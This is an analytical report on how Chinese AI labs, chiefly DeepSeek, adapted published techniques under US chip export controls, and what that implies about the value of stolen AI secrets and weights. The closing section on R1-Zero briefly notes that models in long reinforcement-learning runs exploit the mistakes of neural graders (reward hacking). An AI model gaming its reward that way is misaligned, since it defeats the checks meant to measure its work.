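# How well Chinese AI labs absorb frontier techniques, 2023 to 2026, and what that implies about stolen AI secrets

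## Absorptive capacity and the argument about stolen technology

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and use it. The term comes from management research, where it helps explain why some companies learn much more than others from the same material produced by competitors and universities. Security scholars later borrowed it to debate how much a country gains by stealing technology that it has not managed to develop itself.

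That dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). The leading American AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and in most cases the models themselves. Since 2023 a group of Chinese labs has released strong models despite limited access to the best chips, and observers disagree about how. Some credit the labs' skill at using published techniques. Others point to training on the outputs of American models, or to computing power rented abroad. The answer also matters for judging the value of stolen secrets, because that value depends on how well the recipient can use them.

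### Where the ability comes from

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, traced the ability to what a company already knows. They started from psychology. People learn new material more easily when they can attach it to something familiar: students who already knew the programming language Pascal, for instance, learned the language LISP much more effectively than students who met LISP first. Cohen and Levinthal carried the idea over to companies. A company's own research and development (R&D) produces findings, and it also produces people who can understand other people's findings. One can write their model of what a company knows roughly as

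own research + absorptive capacity × (findings that leak from competitors + knowledge from universities and government labs)

where absorptive capacity itself grows with the company's own research. The multiplication matters most here. A company with no capacity gains nothing from a leak, however large, and the same leak is worth more to a company with more capacity. Theft enlarges the term in brackets and leaves the multiplier where it was.

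Cohen and Levinthal assumed this form, and their evidence for it is indirect. If companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to use. They tested this on the R&D spending of 1,719 business units in American manufacturing between 1975 and 1977. Spending rose with the relevance of basic sciences such as physics, whose findings take work to turn into products, but not with the relevance of applied sciences taken together, whose findings are closer to what a company needs. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies spent more on research where rivals' findings leaked more freely, though this result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the estimation methods. If leaks simply discouraged research, those companies should have spent less. These results all measure spending, so they show only indirectly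 that companies learned from their research.

Computer science was an exception among the applied fields. Companies tended to spend more on R&D where it was more relevant, much as they did with the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this was because computer science moves fast, and a company needs a larger staff to keep up with a fast-moving field. They also expected outside knowledge to be harder to absorb when it is complex, builds on earlier findings, has not been written down, or was produced with other users in mind. AI moves fast and builds heavily on earlier work, which should make it harder to absorb. But researchers have written much of it down, and one lab's results usually concern the same kind of product that other labs are building, so the theory alone does not show how hard AI is to absorb.

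In the same article, Cohen and Levinthal also argue that a company that stops investing in a quickly moving field may never catch up, because it can no longer tell which new developments are important. They call this "lockout". They add that a company cannot acquire this ability just by hiring, since part of it is familiarity with the company's own systems and routines, which new staff gain only by working there.

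Zahra and George (2002), in a review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, split the ability into four steps. An organisation has to acquire outside knowledge, assimilate it (understand it), transform it (combine it with what the organisation already knows and does) and exploit it in a working product. They called the first two steps potential capacity and the last two realised capacity. A lab whose researchers can explain a rival's method but cannot get it to run has only potential capacity.

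### The friction argument

Sceptics about espionage hold that stolen technology yields little because the thief lacks the know-how, organisation and equipment to use it. This friction argument rests on three premises from the work of Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity, and Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who specialise in military technology.

One premise is that the important know-how is tacit, meaning that people know it from practice and have not fully written it down. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, explained why this happens in weapons production. Engineers settle an enormous number of trade-offs among designs, materials and procedures through experience, educated guesses and long rounds of testing. Someone who was not there can see what they chose without knowing why. Gilli and Gilli quoted the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who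 wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli added that stolen designs may be out of date or may contain instructions that outsiders cannot understand.

Another premise is that complex systems need a large supporting base. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, according to Gilli and Gilli, and the number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows much faster than the number of parts. An imitator therefore needs laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and knowledge from earlier projects. The base must also be specific to the system, so a country cannot redeploy its civilian factories to build stealth fighters.

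Gilli and Gilli counted all of this, including equipment, as absorptive capacity. For AI, it is more useful to limit the term to the organisation's ability and treat chips and data centres separately, because a government can withhold chips from a lab without making its researchers less able.

The remaining premise is that the recipient is weak at using what it obtains. Lindsay (2015), in *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, wrote that Chinese cyber operators suffered from information overload and a compartmentalised bureaucracy, and that China struggled to turn even legitimately obtained foreign data into a competitive advantage. He thought this was hardest with the most sophisticated products. His account fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that an organisation's absorptive capacity depends on passing knowledge from the unit that receives it to the unit that can use it, which may be distant.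 Stolen AI secrets would have to pass from a spy agency to a commercial lab, and those are very distant from each other.

Tacit knowledge and complexity would hinder anyone imitating a technology to some degree, whereas weak absorptive capacity is specific to particular organisations at a particular time. Lindsay's short brief describes the China of 2015 in general terms and does not measure how well any Chinese company absorbed technology, so it gives little guidance about a specialised AI lab a decade later.

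Proponents of the friction argument also accept that the value of stolen technology depends on who receives it. In a companion article in The Washington Post, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), Gilli and Gilli wrote that stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there" and faces only one hurdle or a few. The last stretch of a project can be its most expensive, and a single missing detail may hold it up. Their reasoning implies that a well-chosen secret could be worth a lot to a Chinese lab if the lab is already close to the frontier.

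A separate doubt is whether AI resembles a fighter aircraft at all. Gilli and Gilli were arguing partly against scholars who believed that software spreads easily because using it requires no heavy industry. They replied that software makes a weapon more complex, since millions of lines of code must work correctly together and with the hardware. AI fits neither picture well, because anyone can copy a finished model perfectly, like any file, but making one takes thousands of specialised chips and a good deal of engineering judgement.

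### The labs and the chip controls

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Qwen is the name of both a family of models and the team that builds them at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up also founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, builds language models and systems that generate video and speech.

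All five work under American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would mostly refuse, for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The test for chips combined computing speed with the speed of a chip's connection to other chips. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market with a slower connection. In October 2023 the department dropped connection speed from the test, so the H800 also needed a licence. Nvidia then offered the H20, which computes far more slowly but moves data in and out of memory quickly, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

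In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The department blocked the H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the block that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200. Throughout, the rules mainly governed where chips could go, and they generally did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a data centre abroad.

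### How a language model works

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights and the software to use them can run the model.

Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. This stage has usually used most of the training compute, the total computation used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it to imitate good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, in which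 the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Heavy use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a relevance score, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", a large share for "trophy" lets the model connect "it" with the right noun. Because the model compares each new token with every token before it, the work grows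 roughly with the square of the text's length. The stored keys and values also take up more memory as the text gets longer.

A mixture of experts saves computation elsewhere in the model. Designers replace one large block of the network with many smaller sub-networks, the experts, and add a router that sends each token to only a few of them. With 64 equal experts and four in use per token, each token passes through one sixteenth of the experts' parameters, so the model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. But the router may send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. When the experts are on different chips, tokens must also travel between them, and moving data between chips is a weakness of chips like the H800.

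### What a lab could take from a rival

Five kinds of material can pass from one AI lab to another. Published papers describe methods. Open weights are models that their developers let anyone download. Model outputs are a rival system's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, or adversarial distillation when the lab breaks the provider's terms or deceives the provider. The other two kinds are secret. Algorithmic insights are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train or run. Secret weights are a rival's finished but unreleased model file. The four steps of absorption are quite different for each kind.

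| Material | Acquire | Assimilate | Transform | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Free, though often without the data recipe or the failed attempts | Expert readers and trial runs | Rebuilding the method for the lab's own chips and software | A training run |
| Open weights | Free | Little for use; real research to learn why the model works | Further training for new purposes | Chips to run the model |
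| Model outputs | Access to the rival's service | Judgement about which answers are worth learning from | Fitting the answers into the lab's own post-training | A capable model of the lab's own and a training run |
| Secret insights | Theft or a leak | Expert readers and trial runs, often without the surrounding context | Rebuilding the method for the lab's own chips and software | A training run |
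| Secret weights | Theft | Little for use; real research to learn why the model works | Software that can run the model | Chips to run the model |

After the first step, the row for secret insights is nearly the same as the row for published papers. The public record is therefore evidence of how well a lab could use secrets, because a lab that can read a paper, test its claims and rebuild the method on different hardware has shown most of the skills needed to use a stolen insight. Papers are easier to use in some ways, though. They are written to be understood, and other groups often publish working code soon afterwards, whereas a stolen note may be hard to follow without knowledge of a system the reader has never seen. But some insights are short. Knowing only that a certain approach works at large scale can save a lab months of trials, if its researchers can tell a valuable fact from a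 useless one.

Stealing weights avoids most of this effort. The recipient gets a working model without pre-training it, and tacit knowledge matters less because the weights already contain the results of applying it. However, the recipient does not get the training method, so the copy becomes outdated as the original developer builds better models.

The friction argument leaves two questions open for AI. The first is whether capable recipients make stolen insights more valuable than its proponents assume. The second is whether they make stolen weights less necessary, because a lab that can build a nearly equal model has less to gain from copying one. Both depend on how much of the Chinese labs' progress was absorption. If most of it came from distillation or from chips abroad, we could infer much less from their record about what they could do with a rival's secret method.

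## How DeepSeek rebuilt published architectures for restricted chips

In 2023 the leading Chinese models largely followed a design that Meta had published. Meta released Llama in February and Llama 2 in July, each with a paper on the architecture and weights that researchers could download. DeepSeek released its first general model, DeepSeek LLM, in November with up to 67 billion parameters, and wrote that the design largely followed Llama's. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released its Yi models the same month. Yi was so close to Llama that outside developers complained about a few parts that 01.AI had merely renamed, and the company agreed to change the names back. Both labs used Meta's design but trained their own weights from scratch.

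That plan takes a lot of computation, because every token passes through every parameter, and a lot of memory, because the model has to store so much about each earlier token while it writes. DeepSeek's papers from 2024 onwards address one problem or the other, and from V3 on they also address the limits of the restricted chips.

### Smaller experts

DeepSeek's first large departure from Llama was DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design from January 2024. Google researchers had published the basic scheme years earlier, in a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues and then in a system called GShard. DeepSeek divided the experts into many smaller ones, so that the router can choose a more specific combination for each token. It also set aside shared experts that every token uses, so that the other experts do not each have to learn the same common material.

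DeepSeek used this design in V2 in May 2024 and in V3 that December. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A typical layer has one shared expert and 256 others, and the router picks eight of those 256.

Earlier designs discouraged the router from overloading some experts by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. A strong penalty makes the model worse, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them. For V3, DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus. The router ranks the experts by suitability plus bonus and picks the top eight, then weights their outputs by suitability alone. After each step for most of training, the system lowered every overloaded expert's bonus by 0.001 and raised every underused expert's bonus by the same amount. DeepSeek also kept a very small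 penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### A smaller memory for attention

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2, deals with storage. Each layer of a model runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and different heads can pick up different relationships in the text. V3 has 128 heads per layer. Each head's key is a list of 128 numbers, and so is each head's value. While the model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the chip's memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Ordinary attention with these dimensions would have to keep

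128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) = 32,768 numbers

for every token in every layer. But the layer computes all of them from a single list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token at that point, so a lot of what it stores must be redundant. DeepSeek's method works like this:

1. A learned matrix compresses the token's 7,168 numbers into 512.
2. Another matrix produces a separate key of 64 numbers, which carries the token's position in the text. All 128 heads share it.
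3. The model stores these 512 + 64 = 576 numbers and nothing else.
4. When a later token needs them, further matrices expand the 512 numbers into a key and a value for each head.
5. Each head scores the new token's query against the expanded key and the positional key together, and then averages the values as usual.

DeepSeek kept position out of the compressed part, in a separate key, so that the model could skip expanding the keys in step 4. Models commonly mark position by rotating each key through an angle that depends on the token's position. Without the rotation, the model can multiply the expansion matrix into the query once and compare the result directly with the compressed numbers. A rotation between the query and the matrix would differ from token to token, so the model could not combine them once for all tokens.

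Storing 576 numbers per token in each layer, instead of 32,768, makes the cache about 57 times smaller. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, it shrinks from about 4 million bytes per token to about 70,000. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 handles, the cache takes 9 gigabytes instead of about 510, which is far more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H800.

The 57-fold saving is somewhat flattering, because by 2024 many labs had already stopped using ordinary attention in large models. Google researchers had published two ways to let heads share keys and values. In Shazeer's 2019 version, all heads share one key and one value, so the model would store only 256 numbers here, though usually with some loss of quality. Joshua Ainslie and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2023 in which heads share within groups. With eight groups the model stores 2,048 numbers, and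 DeepSeek's saving over that is only 3.6 times. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running DeepSeek's models on Huawei equipment, latent attention cuts the cache by up to 93.3%, which falls between the two comparisons. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as with ordinary attention. If so, latent attention improves on sharing, since it saves more memory than the eight-group version without the quality loss of Shazeer's.

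### Training around a slow link

The H800 computes about as fast as the H100 for AI purposes, but Nvidia cut the connection between chips in the same server from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Those figures appear to count traffic in both directions, and DeepSeek planned V3's training around 160 gigabytes a second. Chips in different servers communicate over a separate network at 50 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek fitted every server with eight network cards to make up for the slower link inside it.

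DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back at nearly every layer. Moving the data took about as long as computing with it. Without a remedy, the chips would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

One remedy was to have the router send each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network between servers once for each server, and a faster link inside the server passes it to the chips that hold its experts. Because the inner link is 3.2 times as fast, a token can reach an average of 3.2 experts in each server with no extra delay. V3 uses eight experts per token and could have used up to 13 without slowing communication.

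DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to move most of the remaining data between chips while they were computing. Training sends each batch of text forward through the layers to get predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the weights. Labs often divide the layers among groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends of the line, so a group of chips can work on one batch going forward and another going backward. While tokens from one batch are travelling to their experts, the chips compute on the other. Some parts of this design came from earlier papers. ZeroBubble split the backward pass into two pieces that a scheduler can move separately, and Chimera ran pipelines in both directions. DualPipe needs a second copy of the model's parameters. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for moving data and wrote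 customised low-level instructions for them.

Many labs also split single matrix multiplications across several chips. This method, called tensor parallelism, requires the chips to exchange data constantly over the link inside the server, which was inefficient on the H800. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training and cut memory use elsewhere so that the model would still fit.

Eight-bit training also reduces traffic. Labs had usually done most of their training arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Using eight bits instead doubles the theoretical speed of the multiplications and halves the data to be moved, but eight bits can express only a narrow range of values. The standard fix is to multiply a whole table of numbers by one scaling factor so that the largest value just fits, but a single extreme value can then squeeze all the ordinary ones towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor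 for every 128 intermediate results and for every 128-by-128 block of weights, so an extreme value harms only its own group. It sent tokens to their experts in eight-bit form but kept the experts' outputs at 16 bits when sending them back, to protect accuracy.

The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up products of eight-bit numbers. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers got around this by moving the partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. They then trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

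Several groups had published work on eight-bit training, and DeepSeek claimed only to be the first to show that it works in a model this large. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons engineers learn some details only by testing, and the 14-bit problem is that kind of detail. DeepSeek discovered it on its own machines and then published it, so at least some of the tacit knowledge in this field soon becomes public.

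### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains the best-known number in the whole story, a training cost of about $5.6 million. The sum is simple:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
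| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so pre-training took about 54 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price.

The reported pre-training hours for V3 are credible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives V3 about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the pre-training hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its peak with eight-bit numbers. A competent team can reach that speed, so the reported hours can be explained without assuming hidden chips.

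But the figure covers only one successful run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and a rental price tells us little about the cost of buying and running a cluster. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. CSIS also wrote, incorrectly, that the $5.6 million left out post-training. The sum includes a very small amount for it, but apparently does not count the cost of training DeepSeek's own R1 series of reasoning models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

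A lab with V3's complete recipe and enough H800s could repeat the final run for about $5.6 million of chip time. A stolen recipe would be valuable largely because it would let the lab skip most of the trials excluded from that figure. DeepSeek has not said what those trials cost.

### Which chips DeepSeek used

DeepSeek had a motive to misreport its chips. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so a Chinese lab that reported using H100s there would be admitting to a breach of American export law.

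The best evidence for DeepSeek's account is the design of V3. CSIS cited the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow connections. Two examples are the four-server limit and the 20 processing units reserved for moving data, which a lab with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to use. The eight-bit work is weaker evidence because DeepSeek attributed the 14-bit limit to its chips' whole generation, which also includes the H100.

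Some Chinese media, however, reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, said DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation: at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It said they also had 10,000 older A100s. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, early enough for DeepSeek to have trained V3 on smuggled chips.

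These claims are compatible, because DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s, as it said, and still have had H100s for experiments or other models. V3's final run needed 2,048 chips, about a fifth of the H800s in SemiAnalysis's count. DeepSeek probably did train V3 on H800s, given how closely the software fits that chip. The claim that it also had H100s rests on anonymous sources, and even by their count, four-fifths of the newer chips were models that Nvidia had at some point been allowed to sell in China. If DeepSeek did have undeclared H100s, it had more computing power for experiments than it admitted, and some of the success now credited to its engineers was due to the extra chips.

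### Sparse attention and V4

Latent attention reduces what a model stores for each token, but the model still compares every new token with every earlier one. DeepSeek changed this in 2025 with V3.2. A small auxiliary network, the "lightning indexer", first gives each earlier token a rough relevance score. It multiplies short queries and keys, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest with learned weights. Full attention then runs only on the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, but each comparison takes very little computation. OpenAI researchers had already published a method for skipping tokens in 2019, but it used fixed patterns, whereas DeepSeek's indexer learns which tokens to keep.

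V4 followed in 2026 in two versions, Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller Flash. Both accept texts of a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), nearly all the layers alternate between two kinds of attention. The first uses learned weights to merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer then selects 1,024 entries to read, out of 250,000 for a million-token text. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 for a text of the same length. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

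DeepSeek estimates that at a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. For V4-Flash, it estimates 10% and 7%. DeepSeek calculated these figures by counting operations and bytes, at the length that most favours the new design. The savings must be much smaller on short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation.

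DeepSeek also changed how layers connect. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes up through the stack. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed "hyper-connections", which widen this list into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked. It fixed this by requiring the numbers in each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one, so that mixing can never amplify the signal, however many layers there are. After careful engineering, the change lengthened the main stage of the training pipeline by 6.7%.

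For most of V4's weights, DeepSeek also replaced the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the new one, Muon, in 2024, and Moonshot had since scaled it up. DeepSeek followed Moonshot's version closely but changed one step of the calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* credits two smaller techniques to OpenAI. One lets an attention head give almost no attention to any earlier token, and the other caps extreme values inside the experts. OpenAI had used both in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and DeepSeek probably took them from there.

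The cap helped with sudden jumps in V4's loss during training. DeepSeek's engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters also helped. This slows training by about 20% while it is on, so the system switches it on only after a jump and later turns it off. DeepSeek published both remedies and admitted that it did not properly understand why they work. A rival can copy them without that understanding, whereas Gilli and Gilli's imitator is stuck when it can see a choice without knowing the reason for it.

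Slow links remained a concern in V4. The engineers split the experts into small groups, so that computing can start on one group while tokens are still travelling to the next. They calculated that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing to hide the transfer time, and that faster links add little. The method sped up ordinary use of the model by 1.5 to 1.73 times on Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek disclosed less about the training run than it had for V3. Its account of V4's pre-training gives token counts and learning rates but not the chips used or the cost.

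In September 2026 DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model adapts YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of the layers reuses keys and values from the lower half. In DeepSeek's version, the upper layers derive their long-range keys and values from the middle layer's output. This change, more sharing between layers, and four-bit storage together cut the long-range part of the cache to 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek says this is about a quarter of V4-Flash's figure and 1/437 of its first model's, which implies that the first model, a Llama-style design from 2023, used about 389,000 bytes per token. Training also became simpler because V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start, while V4-Flash had needed a trillion tokens of training with full attention before it could switch to sparse attention.

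### Copied, adapted or new

DeepSeek put each of these techniques into a working model, so all of them reached exploitation, the last of Zahra and George's four steps. They differ in how much DeepSeek had to transform them first. In the table, "copied" means that DeepSeek changed little, "adapted" means that it altered a published method to solve a problem of its own, and "new" means that the central idea was DeepSeek's, even if that idea built on earlier work.

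| Component | Already public | DeepSeek's change | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design, 2023 | Meta's Llama | Little | Copied |
| Mixture of experts | Google's routing and GShard | Small and shared experts, balancing by bonus | Adapted |
| Latent attention | Heads that share keys and values | One compressed list for all heads | New |
| Eight-bit training | Several smaller-scale methods | Finer scaling, a fix for the 14-bit limit | Adapted |
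| DualPipe | ZeroBubble, Chimera | Hiding expert traffic behind computation | Adapted |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta's method of 2024 | Predictions made in sequence | Adapted |
| Sparse attention | Fixed patterns and other schemes | Learned indexer, then compression in V4 | New |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance's method | Limits on the mixing matrix | Adapted |
| Muon | Jordan's optimiser, Moonshot's scaling | One altered step | Mostly copied |
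| V4's two small techniques | OpenAI and others | None of note | Copied |

In 2024 Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta published multi-token prediction, a way to train a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, each with its own output unit. By December, less than a year later, DeepSeek had trained V3 with a modified version that predicts the tokens one after another, so that each prediction can build on the one before.

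The middle category is the best evidence of what DeepSeek could do with a stolen insight. For mixture of experts, eight-bit arithmetic and hyper-connections, DeepSeek's engineers took a published method, found where it failed on their chips or at their scale, and fixed it. The two new techniques are further evidence that DeepSeek can use outside ideas, if Cohen and Levinthal are right that a company's own research builds that ability.

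The judgements in the table depend heavily on the sources DeepSeek credits in its papers. Those papers cite public work, so they would not reveal a hint from a rival's employee, and they report few failures. The results themselves are better supported. CSIS reported that researchers at American universities had reproduced some of the findings on V3 and R1, and that American companies were already adapting the methods. It also wrote that unnamed American companies had independently found some of DeepSeek's techniques earlier and kept them secret. If DeepSeek reached those results through its own experiments, theft would have saved it time and money but would not have given it anything it could not develop itself.

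## How reasoning models were reproduced after OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek could read the papers behind most of the techniques it adapted for V3 and V4. OpenAI's o1, which started the race to build reasoning models, was a harder test of absorption because OpenAI announced what the model could do but kept the training method secret. Labs that wanted the same ability had to work out how to produce it themselves. A lab that has a fragment of a rival's secret is in roughly the same position.

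### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also said o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Two graphs plotted this improvement on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, against computation on a logarithmic scale.

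OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought, in which the model tried an approach, detected a problem and backtracked. Users of the product saw only summaries. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, how it scored answers or the amount of computation.

Outsiders had several theories about how o1 worked. Some suspected that it explored a tree of possible solutions, as game-playing programs do. Others thought a second model graded each step of the reasoning, because OpenAI had published research on step-by-step grading in 2023. *o1: A Technical Primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, favored the simpler explanation that o1 has learned to search within its own chain of thought, without a separate search procedure.

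The simple approach worked for the labs that tried it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely these labs' methods match o1's, but Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

### The sequence of releases

Technique lag is the time from a method's first public sign to a working implementation at another lab. Counting from the o1-preview announcement gives these lags:

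| Date | Model | Lag | AIME 2024 score | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | – | 44.6% | Access to the model |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 69 days | 52.5% | A chat service |
| 28 November 2024 | Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 days | 50.0% | Weights |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 79.8% | Weights and a paper |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 130 days | 77.5% | A paper and a chat service |

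The developers reported these scores themselves, and each is the share of questions a model gets right with a single answer. The two November models were previews and matched only o1-preview. OpenAI had already reported 74.4% for the full o1 in September, and the January models reached that level. So the lag was about ten weeks for a first working version and a little over four months for a model as good as o1 at competition mathematics.

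The lags could arguably be measured from July 2024, when Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, which became o1. This would add about two months to each lag, but the Reuters report revealed much less about the method than OpenAI's September announcement did.

### GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek did not have to invent a training algorithm after seeing o1. In February 2024, seven months earlier, it had published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a small mathematics model. In GRPO the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Each answer i receives an "advantage":

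Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

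If 12 of the 16 were right, each right answer would get only +0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all 16 were right, or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. A lab therefore needs questions that its model can solve only some of the time.

The full objective averages the following quantity over the group, and training tries to make it as large as possible:

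min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the model would write answer i now, divided by the probability when it wrote that answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a right answer that has become 1.5 times as likely counts as 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 instead of 2.60, and making it even more likely brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

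GRPO simplified proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. PPO normally trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. Training this network takes a lot of computation, and predicting the reward is difficult when the model may later reverse what it has just written. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question.

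*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test on a 16-billion-parameter model in which PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO used a common default setting, but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation and tuning, which helps a lab with few chips. PPO was public too, so any well-staffed lab had a usable algorithm before September 2024.

### R1-Zero

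DeepSeek's simplest experiment, R1-Zero, started from V3-Base, which is V3 before any post-training. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate good answers, and its only instruction to the model was to write its reasoning before its answer.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each. A program checked mathematical answers against the known result and ran test cases on code. It rewarded correct answers and gave a further reward for using the requested format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade reasoning problems, because in long training runs models tend to find and exploit such a grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

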